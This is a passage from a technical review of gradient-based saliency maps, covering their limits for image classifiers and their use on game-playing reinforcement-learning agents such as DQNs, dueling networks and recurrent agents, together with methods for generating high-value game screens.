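at the point (1, 0, 0). The score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0, 0), so only x₁ appears to matter. If x₃ rises to 0.05, the score is still 1 but the gradient is (1, 5, 0), and x₂ now has the largest derivative. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes because ReLUs switch on or off. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 1000 small photographs and compared the direction that changed the map fastest with the direction that changed the prediction fastest. They found that the two can be perpendicular.

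Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made an image's saliency map resemble a target they chose while keeping the network's output nearly the same. They traced the effect to the curvature of the network's output and reduced the effect by replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function when computing the map.

This does not make the original map wrong. In the example above, both gradients are correct, because x₂ has no effect when x₃ is 0 and a strong effect when x₃ is 0.05. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that such maps are meaningless. But someone who reads a map as an explanation of why the network recognised a dog would expect it to apply to an indistinguishable photograph too. A single gradient map can't be relied on to do so, particularly if someone has a reason to manipulate the image.

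### Different scores, same probabilities

An even simpler argument needs no change to the image. It comes from Srinivas and Fleuret's *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The section on gradient maps gave the example of a network with extra weight on a corner pixel, and the argument works for any function. Take a classifier with scores S_k(I) and add the same function g(I) to all of them:

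S̃_k(I) = S_k(I) + g(I).

The new probability of class c is

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(g) exp(S_c) / (exp(g) Σ_k exp(S_k)) = P_c.

The factor exp(g) cancels, so every image keeps its old probabilities. The gradient of the score, however, becomes

∇S̃_c = ∇S_c + ∇g.

Since g can be any function, the new score of any one class can also be any function. Suppose T is a drawing of a teapot and g(I) = T · I − S_dog(I). The new score for "dog" is then T · I, and its gradient is T. The gradient map for "dog" shows a teapot for every photograph, although the network classifies all of them as before. The map would still pass the weight test, because scrambling the weights would also scramble the teapot.

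This undermines the 2013 choice of the class score, which was meant to keep the other classes out of the result. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training determines how much higher "dog" scores than "cat" but not the part that all the scores share, which is included in the "dog" score.

Differentiating a difference between scores removes the problem, since

∇S̃_c − ∇S̃_k = ∇S_c − ∇S_k.

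Suppose a network takes two pixels as input, and its scores for "dog" and "cat" have gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 1). Adding g, with gradient (0, 5), to both scores changes these to (2, 5) and (0, 6), so the second pixel now appears more important than the first for "dog". The difference between the two gradients is (2, −1) in both cases. A map of this difference shows which pixels favour "dog" over "cat", so the user has to choose which class to compare against. Subtracting the average gradient over all classes also removes g. So does differentiating ln P_c, but that gradient shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain of class c.

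Nothing in ordinary training favors teapots, so the argument shows what is possible, not what is typical. Srinivas and Fleuret also trained networks whose scores matched the distribution of real images more closely, and the gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations. Worsening the match had the opposite effect. These results suggest that the shared part influences gradient maps in practice.

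### Images with a known informative region

Nobody knows which pixels an ImageNet classifier uses, so the tests so far do not compare a map with a correct answer. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset in which they knew where the class information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a pattern that is the same for all classes. The digit is on top in some images and at the bottom in others.

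For ordinarily trained networks, the large gradients covered both the block with the digit and the block with no information about the class. When the digit was always on top, the gradients concentrated there. Shah and colleagues concluded that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They proved that this happens for a network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. Adversarially trained networks did much better, and their gradients mostly marked the digit.

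This is clearly a failure to show where the evidence in an image is, but less clearly a failure to measure sensitivity. If a network has learned to detect digits in both places, small changes in the uninformative block may well affect its output, and a large derivative there would then be correct.

The results also differ from those of Yona and Greenfeld, whose gradient maps highlighted the espresso even though its position varied. Yona and Greenfeld started from a network already trained on ImageNet and showed selected examples, so the two experiments are hard to compare. Together, the experiments suggest that gradient maps can highlight the informative region on some tasks and miss it on others, even when the network classifies well.

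### What no attribution method can do

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) asked whether a better method could solve these problems in general. They considered methods that, like integrated gradients, are both complete and linear. Linearity means that a feature's contribution to a sum of models is the sum of its contributions to each model. The theorems also assume that the model can be any function in a sufficiently rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

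Suppose someone uses the contributions to decide whether slightly raising an input will raise the score. Under these assumptions, no rule for deciding this can guarantee better results than guessing. In the worst case, the rule gives "yes" no more often when "yes" is correct than when it is wrong. Similar results hold for other questions about how the model behaves near the image, such as whether it depends on a suspicious feature there.

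A model with one input, x, shows why. The baseline is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 2. One possible score function rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this range. Another rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Any method that satisfies completeness must assign the input a contribution of 1 in both cases, because both scores increase by 1 between the baseline and the input. But raising the input above 2 would raise the first score and lower the second, if each function continues in the same direction.

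The gradient easily distinguishes the two functions, because their slopes are 0.5 and −1. Gradient maps are not complete, so these theorems don't apply to them. The signed derivative is by definition correct for an infinitesimal change, but it can also mislead for larger changes, as it did in the two-pixel network.

These worst-case results show that a method's general properties can't guarantee a useful answer. Integrated gradients could still often be useful on trained networks, which may behave more regularly than the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. For example, to find out what happens if a patch gets brighter, one can brighten it and run the network again.

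### What a pass would establish

A useless map could do well on any of these tests. For each test, the table lists what a good result would support and gives an example of such a map.

| Test | What a pass supports | A useless map that could also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The map depends on the trained weights | Static generated from the weights |
| Deletion without retraining | The network's confidence depends on the marked pixels, or reacts to their replacement | Random pixels, if there is no random order for comparison |
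| Remove-and-retrain | The marked pixels contain information that the rest of the image can't easily replace | A random rectangle |
| Small changes to the image | Nearly identical images have similar maps | A blank map |
| Adding g to every score | The map depends only on differences between scores | A blank map |
| Known informative region | The map finds the evidence for this network on this dataset | A program that looks for digits |

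Combining tests helps, but a method can pass several of them without showing what the network has learned. For example, a program could draw a rectangle at a position calculated from the network's weights and the image's file name. The rectangle would move when the weights change, stay in place when a few pixels change, and do far better than random pixels in remove-and-retrain. Of the tests that compare maps with the network or the data, only the known-region test would reliably expose it. But that test requires an artificial dataset, and a method that works for a network trained on digits in blocks may still fail for the classifier someone wants to understand.

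## What is differentiated when the network plays a game?

To make a gradient map for a classifier, one chooses a class, but for an agent one must first choose a kind of output: an estimate of future reward, a score or probability for an action, or the action itself if it is a number such as a steering angle. The rest of the calculation is the same.

Papers on agents often call the result Jacobian saliency. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every network output with respect to every input. For a deep Q-network that plays Enduro, it has nine rows, one per action, and 28,224 columns, one per value in the four stacked frames. Each row gives a different gradient map and requires its own backward pass.

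### Values and differences between values

A very small agent shows how much the choice of output matters. It sees two pixels and can steer left or right. The first pixel, x₁, is brighter when the road ahead is clear. The second, x₂, is positive when there is a car on the right and negative when there is one on the left. The agent's estimates are

Q(left) = 2x₁ + x₂

Q(right) = 2x₁ − x₂.

If the policy picks both actions equally often, the state value is V = 2x₁, and the map of V is (2, 0). The gradient of Q(left) is (2, 1) and the gradient of Q(right) is (2, −1). Taking absolute values makes both maps (2, 1), even though a car on the right counts for steering left and against steering right. Both maps also make x₁ look more important than x₂, although x₁ has no effect on which action is better.

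The difference Q(left) − Q(right) is 2x₂, and its map, (0, 2), shows only what affects the choice between the two actions. The subtraction has to come before the absolute value, because subtracting one finished map from the other would give (0, 0).

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) uses the gradient of Q(s,a) for the chosen action in Ms. Pac-Man, and interprets it as showing which pixels need the smallest change to affect the action value. The map gave some idea of the relevant area, but it did not make clear which objects mattered or why the agent moved right. One possible reason, based on the two-pixel agent, is that a map of Q(right) also includes everything that makes the situation good or bad regardless of the agent's next action.

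This shared part is probably large in real agents. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* that the action values in a state are often correlated and may be similar. The nearly equal action values in Seaquest are an example. Estimates that stay close across many states must respond similarly to most of the changes between those states, although two estimates that are close in one state can still have different gradients there.

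A DQN's estimate of how good a state is, max Q(s,a), has the same gradient as the value of the currently best action. When two actions are almost tied, a tiny change to the screen can make the other one best, which switches a saliency map of this estimate to a different row of the Jacobian. A map of the difference between the values of two fixed actions does not switch in this way.

A newer approach trains a second network, an explainer, to compare an already trained agent's actions. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes such an explainer, which produces one saliency map per action. Each pixel has a value from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to that action.

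### Probabilities and continuous actions

An actor-critic agent has no action values to subtract, but its policy has a logit z_a for each action, which the softmax turns into probabilities. Training constrains the logits only through these probabilities, so, as with a classifier's scores, adding the same function of the input to every logit doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A map of a single logit can therefore show pixels that have no effect on the choice of action.

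The log-probability avoids this because its gradient compares the action's logit with the average logit under the policy. But as with a classifier, the gradient shrinks as the network becomes certain. Suppose the two-pixel agent has logits of x₂ for left and −x₂ for right. The gradient of ln π(left|s) is then (0, 2) times the probability of steering right. At x₂ = 0 this gives (0, 1). At x₂ = 2 the agent steers left 98% of the time, and the gradient is only about (0, 0.04). The difference between the two logits has a gradient of (0, 2) in both cases, so it is better for comparing a decision's sensitivity across states.

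Action values are more constrained than logits because training fits them to rewards. Adding 3 to every action value would leave the agent's choices unchanged but make its predictions wrong. However, training constrains the predictions only on screens that occur in the game. The corner-pixel example from classifiers therefore still applies if that pixel is always black, with a value of 0. The extra term then changes none of the estimates but appears in every action-value map.

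Some agents choose a number, such as a steering angle. Their network typically outputs a mean μ(s), and the agent draws the action from a normal distribution around it. The natural quantity to differentiate is μ(s). Its derivatives are in degrees per unit of brightness, and their signs show in which direction brightening a pixel changes the steering angle. The log-probability works badly here because its derivative with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ², where σ is the standard deviation, and this is zero when the agent takes the mean action. If σ is fixed, the whole map is then blank, however strongly the steering depends on the screen.

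The table lists what a large value in each map means.

| Output | Changing the pixel strongly affects |
|---|---|
| V(s) | The predicted return from this state |
| Q(s,a) for the chosen action | The predicted return after this action |
| Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) | How much better the network rates a than b |
| Policy logit z_a | The action's score, including any part that all actions share |
| ln π(a\|s) | The probability of a relative to the alternatives |
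| Mean of a continuous action | The size or direction of the action |

### The gradient does not pass through the game

The backward pass runs from one of these outputs to the pixels without passing through the rules of the game. This makes the method practical, because an Atari emulator has no usable derivatives. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) makes the same point about its own gradient-based measure, which requires differentiating the policy but not the simulator.

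A value map shows which pixels affect the network's prediction of the return, and these need not be the things that would change the return itself. Painting over a car on the Enduro screen may raise the predicted return, but the car is still in the game and the agent may now drive into it. Altering the digits of the displayed score may change the prediction even though the agent's future rewards stay the same.

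Conversely, an object can matter a great deal to the return but have no effect on the prediction, because the agent never learned what it is for. To find out what would change the return, one has to change the state of the game, let the agent play on, and compare the rewards it collects.

A classifier's map has a similar limit, since painting whiskers on a photograph does not create a seal. But readers can easily mistake a map of "value" for a map of what is valuable, while they are unlikely to read a "seal" map as a description of how to make seals.

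### Stacked frames

An agent that receives four frames has four derivatives for every screen position. The obvious way to show them is in four maps, one per frame. Combining them into one map can lose information, especially about movement. Suppose an output depends on how much a pixel has brightened since the previous frame, with a weight of 3. The derivative is 3 for the new frame and −3 for the old one. Adding the signed derivatives gives 0, which hides the pixel. Adding their absolute values gives 6, but doesn't show that the output depends on a change over time.

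The derivative for an old frame also describes a change that rarely occurs in games. A pixel changes in the old frame while all later frames stay the same, so a car might appear for one frame and then vanish.

In *The Game Imitation*, Chen and Yi (2017) trained a network to imitate a human player of the fighting game Super Smash Bros. The network took four colour frames, spaced a sixth of a second apart, and passed each through its own convolutional layers before combining them. Chen and Yi published a separate map for each frame, using gradients of the softmax score for the predicted button press.

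In one example, the recent frames had large gradients around the player's character, Pikachu, and the older frames had large gradients around the opponent, Mario. In others, the gradients were stronger in older frames when a character was flying and in recent frames when danger was close. Chen and Yi concluded that the older frames partly served as a substitute for speed and acceleration. That is plausible, but they selected the examples. The four-frame network also predicted the player's buttons only about one percentage point more accurately than the alternatives, one of which used a single frame. The older frames clearly affected the output but seem to have improved accuracy only slightly, although Chen and Yi thought the difference could matter more in live play.

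### Memory

Recurrent agents do not need a stack of frames, because they carry information forward in a memory, a list of numbers h_t that the network updates at every step. The current output can therefore depend on any earlier screen. The chain rule gives the derivative with respect to the screen x_t that the agent saw at an earlier step t:

∂S/∂x_t = ∂S/∂h_T × ∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} × … × ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t × ∂h_t/∂x_t,

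where S is the chosen output at the current step T. A map of only the current screen leaves out all these earlier inputs. It treats the memory as fixed and shows what the newest screen adds to it.

Including the earlier screens creates a different problem, because the formula has one more factor for each step back in time. If each factor shrinks the derivative to 0.9 of its size, only 12% remains after 20 steps. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) finds that in the LSTM, a common recurrent network, the speed of this fading depends largely on the "forget gate", which controls how much of its memory the network keeps.

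They tested LSTM classifiers on artificial sequences of 100 steps that contained noise and one informative stretch. When the stretch was in the middle, the classifier was 98.6% accurate, so it must have used that stretch. Yet the overlap between the saliency map and the informative inputs was 0.000, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the stretch was at the end, the overlap was 0.019. When it was at the start, the classifier was barely better than chance, so the map's failure to highlight the stretch is little evidence against the map. Agents with an LSTM have the same chain of factors as these classifiers, so a dark map for an early screen is weak evidence that the agent has forgotten it.

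Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same derivatives to measure how far back an agent's memory reaches. For each observation in a window of T steps, they computed w_t, the average size of the derivatives of all later outputs with respect to that observation. They then took the weighted average of the distances from the end of the window:

range = Σ_t w_t (T − t) / Σ_t w_t.

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the current observation contains nearly everything the agent needs. An agent with an LSTM had a range of 9.6 steps, while one with a GRU, a simpler recurrent network, had a range of 1.9. When the researchers rebuilt the LSTM agent's memory from a limited number of recent observations, it did best with only the latest one, so its outputs were sensitive to older observations that it did not need.

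The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. In a task that requires repeating the observation from exactly one step earlier, the GRU agent was almost perfect but had a range of 8.4 steps. Part of the excess comes from the formula, which averages over all later outputs but measures every distance from the end of the window. With a window of 32 steps, an agent that depends only on the previous observation would get a range of about 7.7 instead of 1. Comparisons between agents with the same window are more informative than the absolute range.

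Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also write that value outputs often have a longer range than policy outputs, but leave a fuller comparison to future work.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) also tests an LSTM's memory directly, by shrinking it 1% and measuring how much the policy changes. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The paper calls this preliminary, because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

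### Early maps of game-playing networks

The first researchers to apply gradient maps to game-playing networks chose different outputs to differentiate. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critique of such explanations, lists work on Freeway, Enduro and several other Atari games among the early examples.

In *Deep Apprenticeship Learning for Playing Video Games* (2015), Bogdanovic, Markovikj and colleagues trained a network to play Freeway, in which the player crosses a road with many lanes of traffic. They recorded 500,000 pairs of screens and button presses from a human player and trained the network as a classifier to predict the button, without using rewards. Its outputs are class scores, one for each action, although a diagram in the paper labels them Q(s,a). The network scored 17 points, compared with 32 for the human and 11 for an earlier agent that had learned from rewards. Giving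 it one, two or four frames made no significant difference.

Bogdanovic and colleagues mapped the gradient of the output for the chosen action. Cars in the lower half of the screen come from the left, and cars in the upper half come from the right. In the published examples, the map was bright on the left in the lower half and on the right in the upper half, and dark far from the player, even where there were cars. The upper half became brighter when the player was further across. They inferred that the agent had learned to look left first and then right before crossing.

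The maps fit this description, but two example screens are too few to establish a rule. They suggest only that small changes on the side that traffic comes from affected the score of the chosen action more than changes elsewhere. The network receives the whole screen at once, so it does not direct its gaze anywhere.

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied DQNs trained from rewards on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They wanted to describe whole policies, and single maps are too local for that. For each game they recorded 120,000 states, along with the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer in each state. They then plotted the activations using t-SNE, which arranges points in a plane so that similar ones tend to lie close together. Clicking on a point showed the game screen and its gradient map, which they describe as showing the pixels that most affect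 the value prediction.

In Breakout, the groups of points in the t-SNE plot showed that the agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then kept the ball above the bricks. A saliency map of a single screen cannot show this sequence, but it does show which parts of that screen the estimate is sensitive to.

In Seaquest, the player earns points by shooting enemies and, after much longer, by rescuing divers. Zahavy and colleagues studied an agent that scored about 5,000 points, while human experts reach about 100,000. They show three screens with a diver. In the first, the saliency map highlighted the diver and the agent shot at it. In the second, the map highlighted both the diver and an enemy, and in the third it did not highlight the diver. The agent's value estimates also did not rise when a diver was available. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent had not understood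 what divers are for and sometimes treated them as enemies. The main evidence for this is the shooting and the value estimates, since a bright diver on the map could equally mean that the agent had learned to rescue it.

Zahavy and colleagues also found large gradients on the displayed score in several games, and suspected that this kept agents from coping with new levels. In Breakout, the second wall of bricks looks like the first except for the score. Each wall is worth 448 points, and the best agents of the time stopped at around 450. An agent whose estimates depend heavily on the score might fail to recognise that it should play the second wall the same way as the first.

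The maps support the claim that the estimates were sensitive to the score, but they do not show that this sensitivity caused the failure. The score is a legitimate clue to how many bricks are left, so a good predictor of future reward might use it. Zahavy and colleagues observed another obstacle: with few bricks left, the ball sometimes got stuck in a repeating path that hit no bricks. They suggested training an agent without the score pixels, which would test the causal claim much better than more maps would.

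In *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, Sobh and Darwish (2018) differentiated both the policy and the value of an LSTM actor-critic agent that played the shooting game Doom. The agent received a coarse view of the whole screen and a sharper view of its centre. In a task where it had to shoot a monster, the maps for both views were bright around the monster, and the central view's map was more tightly focused on it.

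They also replaced each view with a black image, which tests the agent's reliance on it more directly. The agent kept 61% of its score without the central view but only 42% without the coarse view, so it relied less on the central view, even though that view had the more sharply focused map. The map can still be correct, because it measures sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of losing the whole view. But this result is a reason not to treat a sharply focused map as a sign that an input is essential.

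According to Beylier and colleagues, researchers have mostly used saliency maps of agents for exploration. Their own work relies mainly on layer-wise relevance propagation.

### The dueling network and its two maps

The best-known early maps came from Wang and colleagues, who designed the dueling network. Its shared convolutional layers are followed by two separate sets of fully connected layers, called streams. One stream outputs the state value V(s), a single number, and the other outputs an advantage A(s,a) for each action. The network combines these outputs into action values.

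The obvious way to combine them is to add them, Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a). But then the same action values can come from many different pairs of V and A, because one can add a constant to V and subtract it from every A. Wang and colleagues report that this version performed poorly. They therefore subtracted the average of the advantages:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (1/n) Σ_b A(s,b),

where n is the number of actions. The resulting agent scored 2258 points in Enduro, compared with 1212 for an earlier agent with a single stream.

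They computed the absolute gradient of V, and the absolute gradient of A for the action with the highest advantage. To display them, they put the grey-scale game screen in the green and blue channels of an image and the gradient map in the red channel. They published the pair of maps for two moments in Enduro:

- With no car directly ahead, the value map was bright along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score. The advantage map was mostly dark.
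- With a car immediately in front, the advantage map was bright around that car.

Wang and colleagues explained that the choice of action hardly matters on an empty road and matters a great deal just before a collision. This result matches what the two quantities are supposed to mean, but two moments are little evidence, and the contrast between a dark and a bright map is only meaningful if both use the same scale. The score is bright in the value map even though its digits do not affect how many cars the agent will pass, because the map concerns the network's prediction.

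The formula determines more precisely what the value stream represents. Averaging both sides over all actions makes the advantage terms cancel:

(1/n) Σ_a Q(s,a) = V(s).

V is therefore the plain average of the action values, including those of actions the agent would never take. If the action values are 6, 2 and 7, the value stream must output 5, although the expected return is 7 for an agent that always picks the best action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that V and A lose their original meaning when the average is subtracted, but they subtract it because doing so makes training more stable.

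For an agent that always takes the best action, the true advantage of that action is zero in every state, so the advantage's gradient map would be blank. The map in Enduro is not blank because the network measures advantages against the average across actions instead.

### What the advantage map leaves undetermined

The same formula places a limit on the advantage map. Q determines V, because V is the average action value. It does not determine the individual outputs of the advantage stream. Take any function c(s) of the screen and add it to all of them:

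A′(s,a) = A(s,a) + c(s).

The average of the advantages also rises by c(s), so the subtraction removes it and every action value stays the same. The gradient, however, becomes

∇A′(s,a) = ∇A(s,a) + ∇c(s),

and c can be any function the network is able to compute. This is a direct consequence of the formula, which Wang and colleagues do not discuss in connection with their maps. Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*, write that the average is subtracted to make the solution unique. That holds for V and for the advantages after the subtraction, but not for the numbers that leave the advantage stream.

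The two-pixel agent makes a convenient example. As a dueling network, it could have

V = 2x₁, A(left) = x₂, A(right) = −x₂.

The advantages average to zero, so the action values are 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂, as before. The advantage map for left is (0, 1). If we add 5x₁ to both advantages, they become 5x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − x₂. Their average is now 5x₁, so the action values are still 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. The agent makes the same predictions and takes the same actions on every possible screen, but its advantage map for left has changed from (0, 1) to (5, 1). The clear road now looks five times as important as the other car, although the clear road doesn't affect which way the agent steers.

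There are two simple remedies. The first is to subtract the average before differentiating, which gives

∇A(s,a) − (1/n) Σ_b ∇A(s,b) = ∇Q(s,a) − ∇V(s).

The right-hand side contains only quantities that Q determines, and both versions of the agent get a map of (0, 1). The second remedy is to differentiate the difference between two action values. The c(s) term cancels, so both versions get (0, 2). Neither remedy requires retraining, and the second also works for a DQN with a single stream.

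How much this matters in a trained agent depends on how large the shared part becomes. Training does not directly push it to grow. The derivative of Q(s,a) with respect to the advantage of a is 1 − 1/n, and with respect to each of the other n − 1 advantages it is −1/n, so the derivatives sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the last layer's weights, taken over the actions, at its random starting value. The shared part is then a random mixture of the features the stream has learned, and it need not be small. With optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, the updates no longer cancel, so the average can drift.

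Wang and colleagues' formula for the map appears to use the advantage stream's output before the subtraction, so the Enduro maps may contain such a shared part. The dark map on the empty road is some evidence that the shared part was small at that moment, since a strong one would probably have been visible there. Comparing an agent's map with a centred version would show whether it contains a shared part.

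Newer designs remove the freedom in other ways. Daley and colleagues replace the subtraction with a squared penalty during training, which favours one particular split between V and A. Nagarajan and colleagues do without a separate value stream. Their network outputs one number z_a per action and adds a multiple of the average to all of them,

Q(s,a) = z_a + k × (1/n) Σ_b z_b,

usually with k = n. One can solve this for the z values, so Q determines them completely. They are still not pure comparisons between actions. For the two-pixel agent, z for left is (2/3)x₁ + x₂, so its map is about (0.67, 1), and even here someone who wants to know why the agent steers left rather than right should differentiate the difference.

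## Can one generate the screen that an agent values most?

Gradient ascent can search for such a screen in the same way as it draws a class image, but it usually ends at an image that the game could never show. For an agent that sees a stack s of four frames, the objective is

V(s) − λ‖s‖²,

and the update is the same as for a class image, with ∇V(s) in place of the gradient of the class score.

Maximising Q(s,a) instead of V(s) gives a stack for which the network predicts a high return after action a. The predicted returns for other actions may be just as high, so a is not necessarily better than the alternatives in that situation. To find a situation where steering left is much better than steering right, one would maximise Q(s,left) − Q(s,right).

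### Why the search leaves the game

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) points out that an Atari game's full underlying state is contained in only 1024 bits of memory. The game can therefore produce at most about 2^1024 different stacks, with a few bits added to the exponent for the actions taken between frames. A stack has 28,224 pixel values with 256 brightness levels each, so there are 2^225,792 possible stacks, and the L2 penalty does nothing to keep the search near the few that the game can produce. The penalty also doesn't require the four frames to fit together, so a car could be in an unrelated place in each.

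Training also does not prevent V(s) from rising with the brightness of a corner pixel that is always black in the game. If V(s) does rise this way, gradient ascent brightens that pixel at the first step.

Unlike a class score, a value estimate can be checked against the largest possible return. If the reward never exceeds 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.95, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the network gives a generated image a value of 50, that estimate is wrong, whatever the image looks like.

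### What direct optimisation produced

Such and colleagues released agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, but generated inputs for only two kinds of agent: DQN and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. They started from random noise and shifted the image slightly at each step, sometimes with extra penalties. Units in the first layer gave edge-like patterns for both agents. Rainbow's outputs estimate how likely various returns are, and the image for a low return in Seaquest seemed to show the seabed and the submarine's position. DQN's outputs, which are action values, gave no interpretable image, whether the researchers maximised or minimised them.

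This comparison rests on one representative run of each agent, and the agents differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. The generated images were more useful alongside real frames. For one Rainbow unit, the generated stack contained objects that blinked from frame to frame. When Such and colleagues searched recorded play for the patches that activated the unit most, they found the submarine blinking just before it exploded for lack of oxygen. For another unit, the generated image was unclear, but the patches showed that the unit responded most when the submarine was near the surface.

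Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, generated images that maximised the value and policy outputs of agents that move a simulated robot arm to a red ball. They found the images largely uninterpretable, even with blurring and random shifts and rescaling, though the colours carried some information. For the Fetch arm, agents trained with fixed colours gave mostly red images. One of these agents reached the ball in 99.5% of trials with a blue ball nearby, but in only 24% with a red cube nearby. A similar agent trained with randomly changing colours gave images with more varied colours and succeeded in 96% of trials with the cube.

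A blank image is poor evidence that a unit doesn't matter. Dai and colleagues got an almost black image for one filter, yet switching that filter off reduced the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also tried direct optimisation on a DQN. The results looked nothing like the game, even with most of the simple remedies from image classification, including blurring, total variation and random rotations. They suspected that the agent's features were too simple to reconstruct a whole frame. This is plausible, since an agent can play well without representing the parts of the screen that never affect its rewards.

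### Searching with a learned generator

Rupprecht and colleagues therefore trained a generator on 10,000 frames of the agent's own play. It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each frame into a short code, here with 100 dimensions, and a decoder turns the code back into a frame. They then optimised the code z instead of the pixels. If g(z) is the decoded frame, the chain rule gives

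∇_z V(g(z)) = J_g(z)ᵀ ∇V(s) at s = g(z),

where J_g contains the derivatives of every pixel with respect to every entry of the code. The search still uses the input gradient, but it follows only those parts of the gradient that correspond to changes the generator can make. Brightening a corner pixel that is black in every training frame is unlikely to be one of them.

The generator's training combines three losses:

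- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the original and decoded frames, with more weight on pixels that guided backpropagation marks as salient for the agent. Without these weights, the autoencoder tends to leave out the ball in Pong, which covers very few pixels.
- The agent loss is the squared difference between the agent's outputs for the two frames.
- A third loss keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution decodes to a plausible frame.

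Rupprecht and colleagues tested the generator by having the agent play while seeing only decoded frames. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| Frames the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Decoded, ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Decoded, weighted reconstruction only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Decoded, all three losses | 14 | 109 | 31 |

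The full generator preserved what the agent needed in Pong and Atlantis. In Q*bert the agent lost more than half its score, so the decoded frames must have lacked or distorted something it used. Generated Q*bert screens are therefore less trustworthy.

The user chooses what to optimise. These are the main objectives for an agent with action values:

| Objective | Effect on the action values | Situation sought |
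|---|---|---|
| T⁺ | Raises the lowest | Every action is good |
| T⁻ | Lowers the highest | No action is good |
| T± | Widens the gap between highest and lowest | The choice matters a great deal |
| S⁺ or S⁻ | Raises or lowers the sum | A random action would do well or badly |
| Single action | Raises the value of that action | The agent expects much from it |

For the highest value, the method uses a smooth substitute,

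Σ_i q_i exp(βq_i) / Σ_k exp(βq_k),

where the q_i are the action values and a larger β brings the result closer to the true maximum. For values of 6, 2 and 7 and β = 1, it is about 6.7. Unlike the gradient of the true maximum, its gradient doesn't jump when a different action becomes the best. A further penalty keeps the code close to the normal distribution, much as the 2013 penalty keeps an image close to the training mean.

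In a driving simulator, 73% of the generated screens differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, so they were not just copies. This measures novelty but not realism, since an impossible scene would also count as new. Measuring realism would require the distance to the nearest valid state, which *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses to define a realistic state.

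### Low oxygen in Seaquest and pedestrians on the road

In Seaquest the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. When Rupprecht and colleagues maximised the value of one action at a time for a DQN, many of the generated screens showed little oxygen. Low oxygen would make sense for the action "up", but it also appeared for all the other actions. They concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched the agent play several times, and its main cause of death was suffocation rather than collisions with enemies.

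The play-throughs are stronger evidence than the generated screens. An agent that often suffocates also produces many training frames with low oxygen, so the generator may draw a nearly empty oxygen meter whatever the objective. Comparing these screens with random ones from the generator would show how much the optimisation contributed. The interpretation of the screens also depends on the objective. T± also produced low-oxygen screens for ACKTR, an actor-critic agent, but Rupprecht and colleagues interpreted those as situations that the agent associated with both a good and a bad outcome.

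One can also find this kind of flaw without generating screens. Such and colleagues compared videos of different Seaquest agents side by side and saw that agents trained with three of the seven algorithms dived to the bottom and shot fish until the agents ran out of oxygen. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that looking through the 10,000 training frames would have revealed their agent's flaw, but argue that looking at a handful of generated screens is much easier.

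In the driving simulator, Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. The T⁻ screens, which show situations the agent rates as bad, contained cars, traffic lights and intersections but no imminent collision with a person. The researchers suspected that the agent didn't recognise the danger, so they tested it among pedestrians who crossed without looking, and it ran them over. The images alone could not have established that the agent missed the danger, because the generator had learned from the same careful pedestrians and may have been unable to draw a person stepping in front of the car.

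### Generated screens and maps of real frames

A gradient map is computed for a given frame, so someone who never examines a low-oxygen screen won't learn from maps how the agent responds to one. A generator can produce such a screen unprompted, but the screen doesn't show which of its parts raised the agent's value estimate.

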